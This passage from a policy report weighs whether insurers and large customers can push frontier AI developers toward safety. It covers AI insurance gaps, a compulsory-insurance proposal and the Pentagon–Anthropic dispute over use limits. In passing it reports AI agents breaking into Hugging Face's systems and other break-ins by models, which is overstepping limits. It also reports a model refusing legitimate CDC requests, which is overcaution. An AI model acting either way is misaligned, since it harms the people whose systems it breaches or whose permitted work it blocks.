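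Hackers also respond to insurance, unlike natural hazards such as tornadoes. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, point out that when insurers pay ransoms, the money helps finance more attacks, which makes more companies want insurance.

The other weak case is directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the people who run a company when shareholders or others sue them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers often did nothing that would seriously limit corporate misconduct. One likely reason is that the managers the insurer should watch help choose it, while the company usually pays the premium. An insurer that demanded to sit in on board meetings would lose business to one that did not. The policies may therefore make managers less afraid of lawsuits without making them more honest.

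### Why nuclear power was different

Nuclear insurers cover about two dozen companies that run similar plants. An engineer who finds a fault at one plant can check for it at the others, and inspecting a site costs little compared with what the insurer could lose there. Cyber insurers have huge numbers of clients with different systems, and many of these clients are too small to be worth a visit. Directors' insurers have fewer clients, but inspectors can't test a board's honesty as easily as they can test equipment.

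It is also easier to trace what went wrong in a nuclear accident. A meltdown happens at a known place, and investigators can usually find out which equipment failed and what the operators did, so the insurer can reward the precautions that work. Cyber insurers struggle to do this because attackers change their methods, and a defence that would have stopped last year's attack may not stop the next. Insurers that cover company directors also struggle, because misconduct may stay hidden for years.

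NEIL's members own it, so each of them loses money when another member has an expensive accident. They also can't buy the cover elsewhere, so no rival insurer can attract a careless operator by scrutinizing it less. This avoids the competition problem that Abraham and Schwarcz described.

A monopoly insurer can have a reason to discourage safety improvements, though. Trout notes that courts usually judge a firm in a negligence case by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry against such claims would gain by bringing the worst firms up to the usual standard, but might lose by raising the standard itself. This danger is smaller for NEIL because it pays for damaged property whether or not anyone was negligent.

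The regulator was probably the most important difference, because the NRC made operators buy the insurance and could close a plant when INPO's advice failed. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that when the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered copying INPO for oil companies, it stressed that nuclear operators depend completely on government permission. Its co-chairman also wanted any new body to supplement strong federal regulation. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likewise calls compulsory insurance "not a substitute for regulation".

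In 2026 the NRC was losing staff unusually fast, and the White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. An NRC commissioner told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. INPO and NEIL can continue to inspect plants without those staff, but an operator like the one that ignored Pate's first letter and heeded his second would have less to fear from a regulator that could no longer tell when to close a plant.

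## Can insurers discipline frontier AI developers?

In 2026 insurers had little influence over the largest AI developers because they sold those companies so little cover. According to National Law Review, Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that the market for AI-specific insurance was "nascent and evolving", and that it might not find cover for some liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". It also said its existing policies might not pay for all the harm from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but people who sell AI insurance describe the same shortage.

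### What can a developer insure?

Developers hold the same kinds of insurance as other large companies. General liability insurance pays when a company's product injures someone or damages property. Errors-and-omissions insurance pays when its faulty work costs a client money, and cyber insurance pays after a break-in or data leak. Trout wrote in 2025 that brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. He thought they would cover much less in a catastrophe. Nearly all exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue over it.

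The attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models shows another gap in insurance cover. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, says the victim's cyber policy may well pay in such a case, because typical policies cover unauthorised access by anyone or anything. The company that ran the agents is less likely to be covered, because its own cyber policy will not automatically cover damage to somebody else's systems, and its errors-and-omissions policy will generally require a claim that the company itself did something wrong.

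A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, puts the limit of Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models at $50 million. Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sold it.

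OpenAI had secured about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks by October 2025, according to unnamed people cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That amount is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue a year later. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

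Even if insurers were far more generous, they could not fully cover the largest accidents. Trout notes that the biggest single policies for airlines and nuclear operators have limits in the low billions, and he estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage by combining policies. A $50 billion disaster would cost two and a half times that. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public. If so, it could pay victims far more than insurers could, as long as it had not yet spent the money on computing.

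### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Much of the news about insurers and AI concerns businesses that use AI models rather than frontier developers. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered three exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. According to National Law Review, the broadest removes general liability coverage for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel if they arise from generative AI. The second removes coverage only for wrongs such as libel, and the third removes coverage for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

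By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That count overstates how many insurers exclude AI, because an insurer that works nationwide files in many states, and filing an exclusion only gives the insurer the option of using it. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Bloomberg Law called the rollout of AI exclusions limited.

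Some insurers want to go further. WR Berkley, for example, proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers were worried by cases such as the court order that made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that such exclusions were a backward step and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it.

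Other insurers see AI risks as a new market. Cowbell plans, from January 2027, to cover small and medium-sized American businesses if their AI agents exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

An exclusion in an airline's policy places no obligation on the company that built the airline's chatbot, but it may affect that developer indirectly if the airline responds by asking it to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. Insurers could also attach Verisk's forms to a developer's own policy, but a developer with $131 billion has less reason to worry about losing coverage than a small business does.

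### Why insurers hold back

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay about $100 million a year for 100 claims, and will very rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model and lose money only if that model has a serious fault, which happens once in a hundred years on average. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

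Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk. The insurer Allianz Commercial has seen AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and businesses in its annual survey now rank AI second among their worries, up from tenth. Yet IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that AI would not be among the 20 largest causes of Allianz's commercial claims. Allianz believes the claims understate the problem, partly because insurers record some AI losses as cyberattacks or product faults, but it also sells insurance and so gains if businesses worry. An MIT database lists 453 AI incidents in 2025, up from 179 in 2023, which supports Allianz's view that incidents are becoming more common, though more people were also using AI and looking for incidents.

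The past may be a poor guide for insurers because the systems change so fast. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in 2026, so an insurer that examined one model in the spring could have been covering another by autumn. Some insurers therefore cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could exclude every frontier model, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

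### Does refusing cover deter a developer?

An AI developer can release a model that it cannot insure, because neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois include liability insurance among their main requirements. An electricity company, by contrast, cannot legally run a nuclear reactor without insurance. According to Trout, business customers do expect AI developers to have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but the developers already have those.

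Investors do not seem to have treated Anthropic's lack of catastrophe cover as a warning. The company disclosed it prominently, but investors still reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

Refusing coverage avoids moral hazard, but it leaves the developer facing liability alone, with no insurer to inspect or advise it. In the earlier example of a close race, an expected liability of $50 million could not outweigh a gain of $210 million.

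A willing insurer would not necessarily do better. If it covered $20 billion of the $50 billion disaster in that example, the tests would reduce its expected losses by $20 million a year, so it could cut the premium by at most that much in return. The discount would pay for tests costing $10 million but would not offset $200 million of business lost to a rival. The insurer could hold back a developer in a race only if it made the tests a condition of cover and the developer needed that cover.

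Directors' and officers' insurance might offer more leverage, because it protects the people who make the decisions. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that developers signed in September 2026. If employees reported a safety problem under the accord and managers ignored it, an insurer might refuse to cover those managers when someone sued them. The risk of losing coverage could make executives more careful, but also reluctant to have problems written down.

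### Tests that come with a policy

Insurers often test an AI system in simulations to estimate its error rate before they cover it. The Wall Street Journal called this a de facto audit. It also reported that developers buy policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider examined the system and was willing to risk money on it.

But an insurer will spend little on an examination when the policy is small. If it sees a 1 percent chance of paying out the full $50 million, its expected loss is $500,000, and it will not spend millions on engineers to reduce that. People in the industry told Trout that policies get much more attention once their limits exceed about $100 million. Insurers also test for the errors that the policy covers. A model that rarely gives a customer a wrong answer might still help someone build a weapon, and an insurer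 that has excluded that risk has no reason to check for it. Investors and officials could then wrongly take a certificate of reliability as evidence that the model is safe.

### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout agrees that the market will not produce useful catastrophe insurance by itself. He proposes that governments require it, but only for the few frontier developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, but Trout states that the company did not fund his study. His advice doesn't obviously favour his employer, because he opposes a broad mandate covering everyday AI mistakes, which would bring companies like his many more customers than his own proposal would.

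Trout had expected to find that developers take too little care mainly because they could not pay for a disaster, as he and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil had argued before. He compared their finances with the $20 billion that insurers might cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. Anthropic's growth since then makes inability to pay an even weaker explanation. Trout valued the company at about $60 billion when he wrote, and a year later it was worth $1.5 trillion.

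He considers several other problems more important.

The first is the race for customers. Developers have good commercial reasons to reduce frequent errors, which annoy users, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few sales. Trout points to reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous abilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measures opinion, so it is better evidence of concern about neglect than of neglect itself.

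Safety research is also easy for rivals to copy. Suppose a new method costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million after paying for it, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million.

A catastrophe at one developer could damage the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Trout adds that this danger remains even if developers mean well. If each of six developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one releases it.

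Finally, he thinks that founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that the founder who builds the most powerful system fastest is likely to underestimate the danger most. Developers may also expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital. Insurers are used to thinking about rare disasters, and regulators require them to hold enough capital to survive one.

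### Why a narrow mandate and a mutual?

A broad mandate would require many companies to insure against a wide range of accidents, perhaps for $100 million each. Trout expects insurers would compete for this business, make little effort to understand the systems beforehand and learn from claims as they came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The richest developers would meet the requirement through pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only firm they cover. A captive gives its owner no new reason to be careful, since the money stays in the same business and the insurer's managers answer to the developer.

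Trout's preferred mandate would require each frontier developer to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. The policy could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or harm from the widespread use of AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a pure captive.

Insurers told Trout that a few might cover a few hundred million dollars of this risk, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit. He expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If developers refused, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more and do less to prevent accidents. In either case, one specialised insurer would cover the whole frontier industry. It could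 pay for safety research without losing the benefit to competing insurers, and developers could lend it their engineers.

At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the premium alone would not change its plans. An insurer's expected saving from the month of tests would be only $2 million. The mandate would work mainly because the mutual could refuse cover, which would stop a developer from operating legally.

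This makes the mutual's ownership a serious weakness. Five developers would judge each other's models while competing for the same customers. They might agree to go easy on one another, or use safety as an excuse to delay a rival. They would also have to reveal secrets to an organisation that their competitors partly own. Trout acknowledges the trust and competition-law problems, and thinks a mandate with the government's approval could overcome them. Nuclear operators cooperated, but most served separate territories and didn't fear losing customers to each other.

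### Can anyone price the risk?

An insurer has no past claims from which to calculate a sensible premium for a catastrophe that has never happened. A yearly premium of $200 million for $2 billion of cover would be about right if the chance of a full claim were one in ten each year, but a hundred times too high if the chance were one in a thousand, because the average cost would then be only $2 million a year.

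Trout replies that insurers have coped with dangers they knew about but could not measure well, including nuclear accidents and the effect of pandemics on life insurance. They did badly with dangers they had not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of 2020, but governments and markets had not foreseen those either. He would therefore require the insurer to search systematically for new threats. Before 2000, for example, insurers feared that old software would fail when the date changed, so they excluded those losses and pressed clients to repair their systems. But everyone already knew what that fault was and when it would appear.

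An insurer may be able to encourage safety without setting the right price, but it must know which developers are more dangerous and which precautions help. Even if a premium were a hundred times too high, a developer would still have a reason to improve its testing if doing so lowered the premium by enough. Insurers have not yet shown that they can make these comparisons for catastrophic risks.

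### Who caused the harm?

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it doesn't protect victims who cannot prove what caused their loss. A hacker may use several models along with ordinary software, and the victim may never learn which of them caused the harm. Trout accepts that under current law developers would probably not be liable for many harms caused by interactions among large numbers of AI agents.

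Trout wants the law to make developers strictly and exclusively liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a limit, as American law does in effect for nuclear operators. Victims would not have to work out which company in a long chain to sue. But they would still have to link the disaster to a particular model, and a cyberattack may leave no trace of the model that helped plan it. Where victims can't make that link, the insurer would gain little by preventing the harm, even under Trout's proposed law.

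### Would insurance weaken regulation?

Legislators who have made developers buy insurance might decide that this is enough. Developers could encourage this view, since a yearly premium is much easier to bear than a regulator who can block a model. Trout does not compare insurance with licensing in detail, but he cites research arguing that the constant threat of stricter rules kept nuclear operators cooperating with each other on safety. This is a good argument for having both insurance and licensing, but it doesn't show that a legislature would provide both.

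Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical of this approach, because their study of cyber insurance showed that an insurer can pay out less without making anyone safer. Trout cites their work for the prediction that insurers will either refuse to cover AI risks or fill the policies with exclusions.

The market in 2026 looks much as Schwarcz and Wolff would expect. Trout largely agrees with them about voluntary insurance, and his proposed ban on certain exclusions is meant to prevent the failures they describe. Strict liability would also reduce legal disputes. No government has required frontier developers to buy catastrophe cover, so it is untested whether a compulsory insurer would then invest in safety.

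### A government backstop

Some people in the industry want the American government to accept part of the liability, while others want it to help private insurers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS, proposes four policies to build a market in which insurance speeds up the adoption of AI. Businesses benefit from cover that makes them comfortable using AI, but providing it is a different aim from making developers more careful.

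A government backstop could weaken a developer's incentive to take care, just as a lack of assets does. Suppose the government agreed to pay everything above $5 billion after an AI disaster. A developer with $131 billion would then act like one with $5 billion. It would expect the extra month of tests to save it $5 million instead of $50 million, and would skip them even without a race. If the government paid only above $20 billion, the expected saving would be $20 million, and the tests would still be worth their cost without a race.

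The government has helped create insurance markets before. Affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the September 11 attacks, and Trout observes that insurers studied the risk seriously after the government pushed them back into the market. But moral hazard is a greater danger with AI, because a developer decides how to train and test its model, while an office tower's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack.

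Trout has suggested that the government charge developers premiums, set higher for greater risk, to cover disasters too large for private insurers. The premiums would work like a tax on risk and could fund safety research. Alternatively, the government could compensate victims without making them wait for a court case, then recover the money from the developer. Either version would need officials who could judge how dangerous a model was or prove who had caused the harm, which private insurers still can't do.

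## Do large customers push developers towards safety or away from it?

The clothing industry offers some of the best evidence that large customers can make their suppliers safer. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Searchers found the labels of Western brands in the rubble, and unions and shoppers demanded that the brands act. More than 200 companies, mostly European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a binding agreement with trade unions. A second group of mostly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both groups sent engineers into factories, and their members agreed to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs.

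The economist Laura Boudreau tested part of this system in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. In Boudreau's experiment, 29 clothing buyers enforced the law for nearly a year at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories, which she compared with the other half. Enforcement made factories more likely to comply, and the stronger committees slightly improved objective measures of safety. It did not reduce wages, employment or productivity. Well-run factories improved most, while badly run ones did not improve and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

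The study covered the committees but not the structural repairs, so it doesn't measure everything the buyers achieved. Still, the gain was small for buyers with so much leverage. A factory that lost these buyers lost much of its export trade, while the buyers could move their orders to another factory. By contrast, a business that buys from a frontier AI developer has only a few alternatives, and its own customers may not know whose model it uses.

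### Southwest's million-dollar clause

A large customer can also give a supplier a financial reason to avoid a precaution. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s and wanted its pilots to switch to the 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. The House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed in 2011 to cut Southwest's price by $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million.

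This gave Boeing a reason to play down the MCAS software, because an unfamiliar system might have led the FAA to require more training. The clause was probably not decisive, since other airlines also wanted to avoid retraining and Boeing used the promise of minimal training to sell the MAX against Airbus. But it created a bad incentive, because Boeing and Southwest could both save money by avoiding the training while passengers bore much of the risk.

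A crash would have badly hurt Southwest, so it had a strong interest in safe planes, but it did not know how dangerous MCAS was. Another airline, Lion Air, considered simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017, and messages that Boeing later gave Congress show Boeing staff trying to talk the airline out of it. Lion Air had the first MAX crash the next year. Even a customer that asks for more safety may give way when the supplier knows much more about the product.

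### The Pentagon's demand

The most important dispute between a frontier developer and a customer was about removing limits on a model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Each was worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

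Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the company could not see what the military asked Claude and could not change or shut down a model once the military had it. It also records that the limits were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

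In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

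Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department.

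The contract was a small part of the threat. Its full value, $200 million over two years, equals a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the California court that the full ban, which it faced for keeping two limits on its model, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue that year. That is far more than the EU could have fined it in 2026 for breaking the EU's safety rules, which was at most about $138 million.

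### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks the same day that Trump and Hegseth excluded Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and a critic told Fortune (2026) that the policies it relied on could change later.

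OpenAI strengthened the contract within days by adding that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also assured Altman that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a loophole. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, though Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

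The Pentagon applied the same pressure to the rest of the industry. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. In February he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Google also supplied the Pentagon, though some Google employees protested.

Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. American forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September, more than six months after Hegseth announced the ban, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) still described the move as under way.

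### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over one of the exclusions and in Washington over the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that the law behind the exclusion challenged in California covered sabotage by an adversary, and that nobody had shown a real reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

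On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other exclusion by 2 to 1. National Law Review explains that this exclusion relied on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which includes the possibility that any person may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company's motives were good. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said the word should cover only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

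The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, but they also read the government's motives differently. The government had kept negotiating after Amodei spoke out, and on 4 March its negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear Anthropic and wanted to make an example of it. The court majority in Washington saw a dispute about a contract term, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

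Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The ban on using Claude in Pentagon work remained in force, but it did not cover the rest of the federal government.

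### Punishing a safety limit, or refusing a veto?

Anthropic's supporters see the Pentagon as a customer punishing a supplier for a safety limit. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so the Pentagon could have bought unrestricted models elsewhere. Instead, Hegseth tried to stop companies that supplied the military from buying Claude even for unrelated work, whereas an ordinary customer can withdraw only its own orders. Lin called this a secondary boycott and wrote that the government was using its power as a sovereign rather than acting as a party to a contract.

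The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how to fight within the law. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time for permission. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold access or set conditions on it is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Katsas worried that an overly constrained model could stop working and make an important operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern is reasonable if a model's training makes it refuse tasks, although Anthropic could not switch off a model the military already had.

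The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier whose terms it could accept, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose one, but that does not justify Hegseth's attempt to ban unrelated business. Michael's account of the dispute was also broader than the one in the court record. He said on CNBC in November that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, but by the end of the negotiations only the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained.

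The episode shows how much power a customer can have when it is also a government. The Pentagon used its contractors' dependence on it to spread a ban on a company that had kept two limits, much as clothing brands had used their suppliers' dependence to spread safety rules through the industry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors using Claude risked breaking their federal contracts. National Law Review noted that some contractors might remove Anthropic's products entirely because it was unclear which of their systems the ban covered.

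### Do limits on use reduce catastrophic risk?

Anthropic's two limits concern what a customer does with a finished model. They would not make a developer train its next model more carefully, test it longer, guard it against theft or stop it escaping from a test. Neither limit would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and neither would stop a criminal from using a model to design a biological weapon.

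The ban on autonomous weapons is more clearly connected to accidents. A model that misidentifies targets could kill many people before anyone intervenes, and Anthropic objected partly because Claude would make such mistakes. Amodei also feared that AI surveillance could help a government become totalitarian, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Whether this counts as a catastrophic risk, as a bioweapon does, depends on how broadly the term is defined. California's SB 53 would not cover totalitarianism, because it counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

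The dispute may matter more for the safeguards that developers build into models. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons restricts the model's functions, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude to refuse some government tasks. The Pentagon has not objected to the bioweapon safeguard. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a good motive would not by itself protect the developer from exclusion.

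The Pentagon also sought models that refused less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording, and both sides denied that it was in the final contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation. The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even if the document was only a draft, it is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

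A model that refuses fewer requests is not always more dangerous. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic worked with it to allow its legitimate work. It is difficult to help such a customer without creating a version that would be equally helpful to someone who stole it or used it without authorization.

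### What business customers ask for

Most large customers' contracts deal mainly with risks to the customer's own business. In the standard business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train models on a customer's data by default and to defend customers against certain copyright claims. They generally capped their liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous year. A customer that paid $10 million a year and lost $100 million could therefore recover only about $10 million in most disputes. The largest buyers negotiate their own contracts, usually in private, and may get better protection.

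These demands can improve safety. A bank that insists on strong security makes its data harder to steal, and some of the same defences may protect the model. A company that lets an AI agent change its accounts will want the agent to stay within its instructions. But the standard terms give customers no right to delay a release because a model might help somebody attack strangers. A bank would gain little from paying for that right, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

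The biggest customers might spend enough to influence a developer. Anthropic's top five customers brought in about a quarter of its $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $185 million a month each on average. In a close race, a developer would gain an estimated $210 million by skipping an extra month of testing. One of these customers could not offset that gain by stopping its orders for a month, especially since Anthropic would lose only the profit on them. Several customers acting together might, but they would have to know that the developer had skipped the tests and want the tests more than the new model. Customers that face competition in their own markets often want the best model early.

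### How easily can a business leave?

Businesses can switch developers more easily than airlines can switch aircraft makers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models from several developers through their cloud services, so a customer may be able to change models without finding a new cloud supplier. In a 2025 survey of 100 executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 percent said their companies used five or more models. Using several models makes a company's threat to move some work to another developer more believable.

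However, a customer that has another supplier may not switch to it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders in 2025 and found that only 11 percent had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Both surveys are old for this market. Agents may have made switching harder since then, because a company that switches must rewrite and test the instructions for each task an agent carries out. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude even with a presidential order and several willing suppliers.

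Business customers reacted quickly when the government threatened Anthropic. More than 100 contacted the company about the ban, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These customers were worried about their own legal position and their association with Anthropic, not about unsafe conduct. Their reaction still shows that customers can put pressure on a developer when they feel at risk themselves.

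### Did demand fall after the 2026 incidents?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave customers an unusually public reason to doubt that OpenAI was careful, but the company's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew almost as fast, despite the break-ins by its own models. If many customers left because of these incidents, new business more than made up for the lost revenue.

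OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, so growth of this size could hide a real effect. GPT-6 also brought in new sales after its release in September, and some customers may not have been free to leave because contracts can run for a year. Nobody has compared customers who knew about the incidents with similar customers who did not. Demand did not collapse, but the figures cannot show whether a few careful buyers went elsewhere.

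Customers' response to weaker models was easier to see, as when OpenAI's sales stalled after GPT-6.2. Other causes may have contributed to the stall, including any delayed loss of trust after the summer. Still, the pattern fits a market in which buyers notice poor answers every day but rarely feel the effects of poor testing. The study of American polluters by Karpoff and colleagues is consistent with this.

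An incident that damaged customers' own systems would probably affect sales more than one that harmed only outsiders. If those customers then demanded proof of better testing, outsiders would benefit too, at least where the same tests catch both kinds of failure.

### When the developer drops the customer

A customer that depends on a developer may itself face the threat of losing access. Cursor makes a popular tool in which programmers write software with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX bought Cursor, making it a sister company of SpaceXAI, one of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI then announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

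Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it sharply reduced access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. Both developers were responding to a rival's actual or expected ownership of the tool, not to a complaint about safety. But a company that builds its product on one developer's models will notice how quickly it can lose access. Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice. It could offer other models, but programmers who preferred OpenAI's might leave. A tool like this therefore has little to gain from threatening its supplier over a skipped safety test.

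## Can employees of AI developers stop unsafe conduct?

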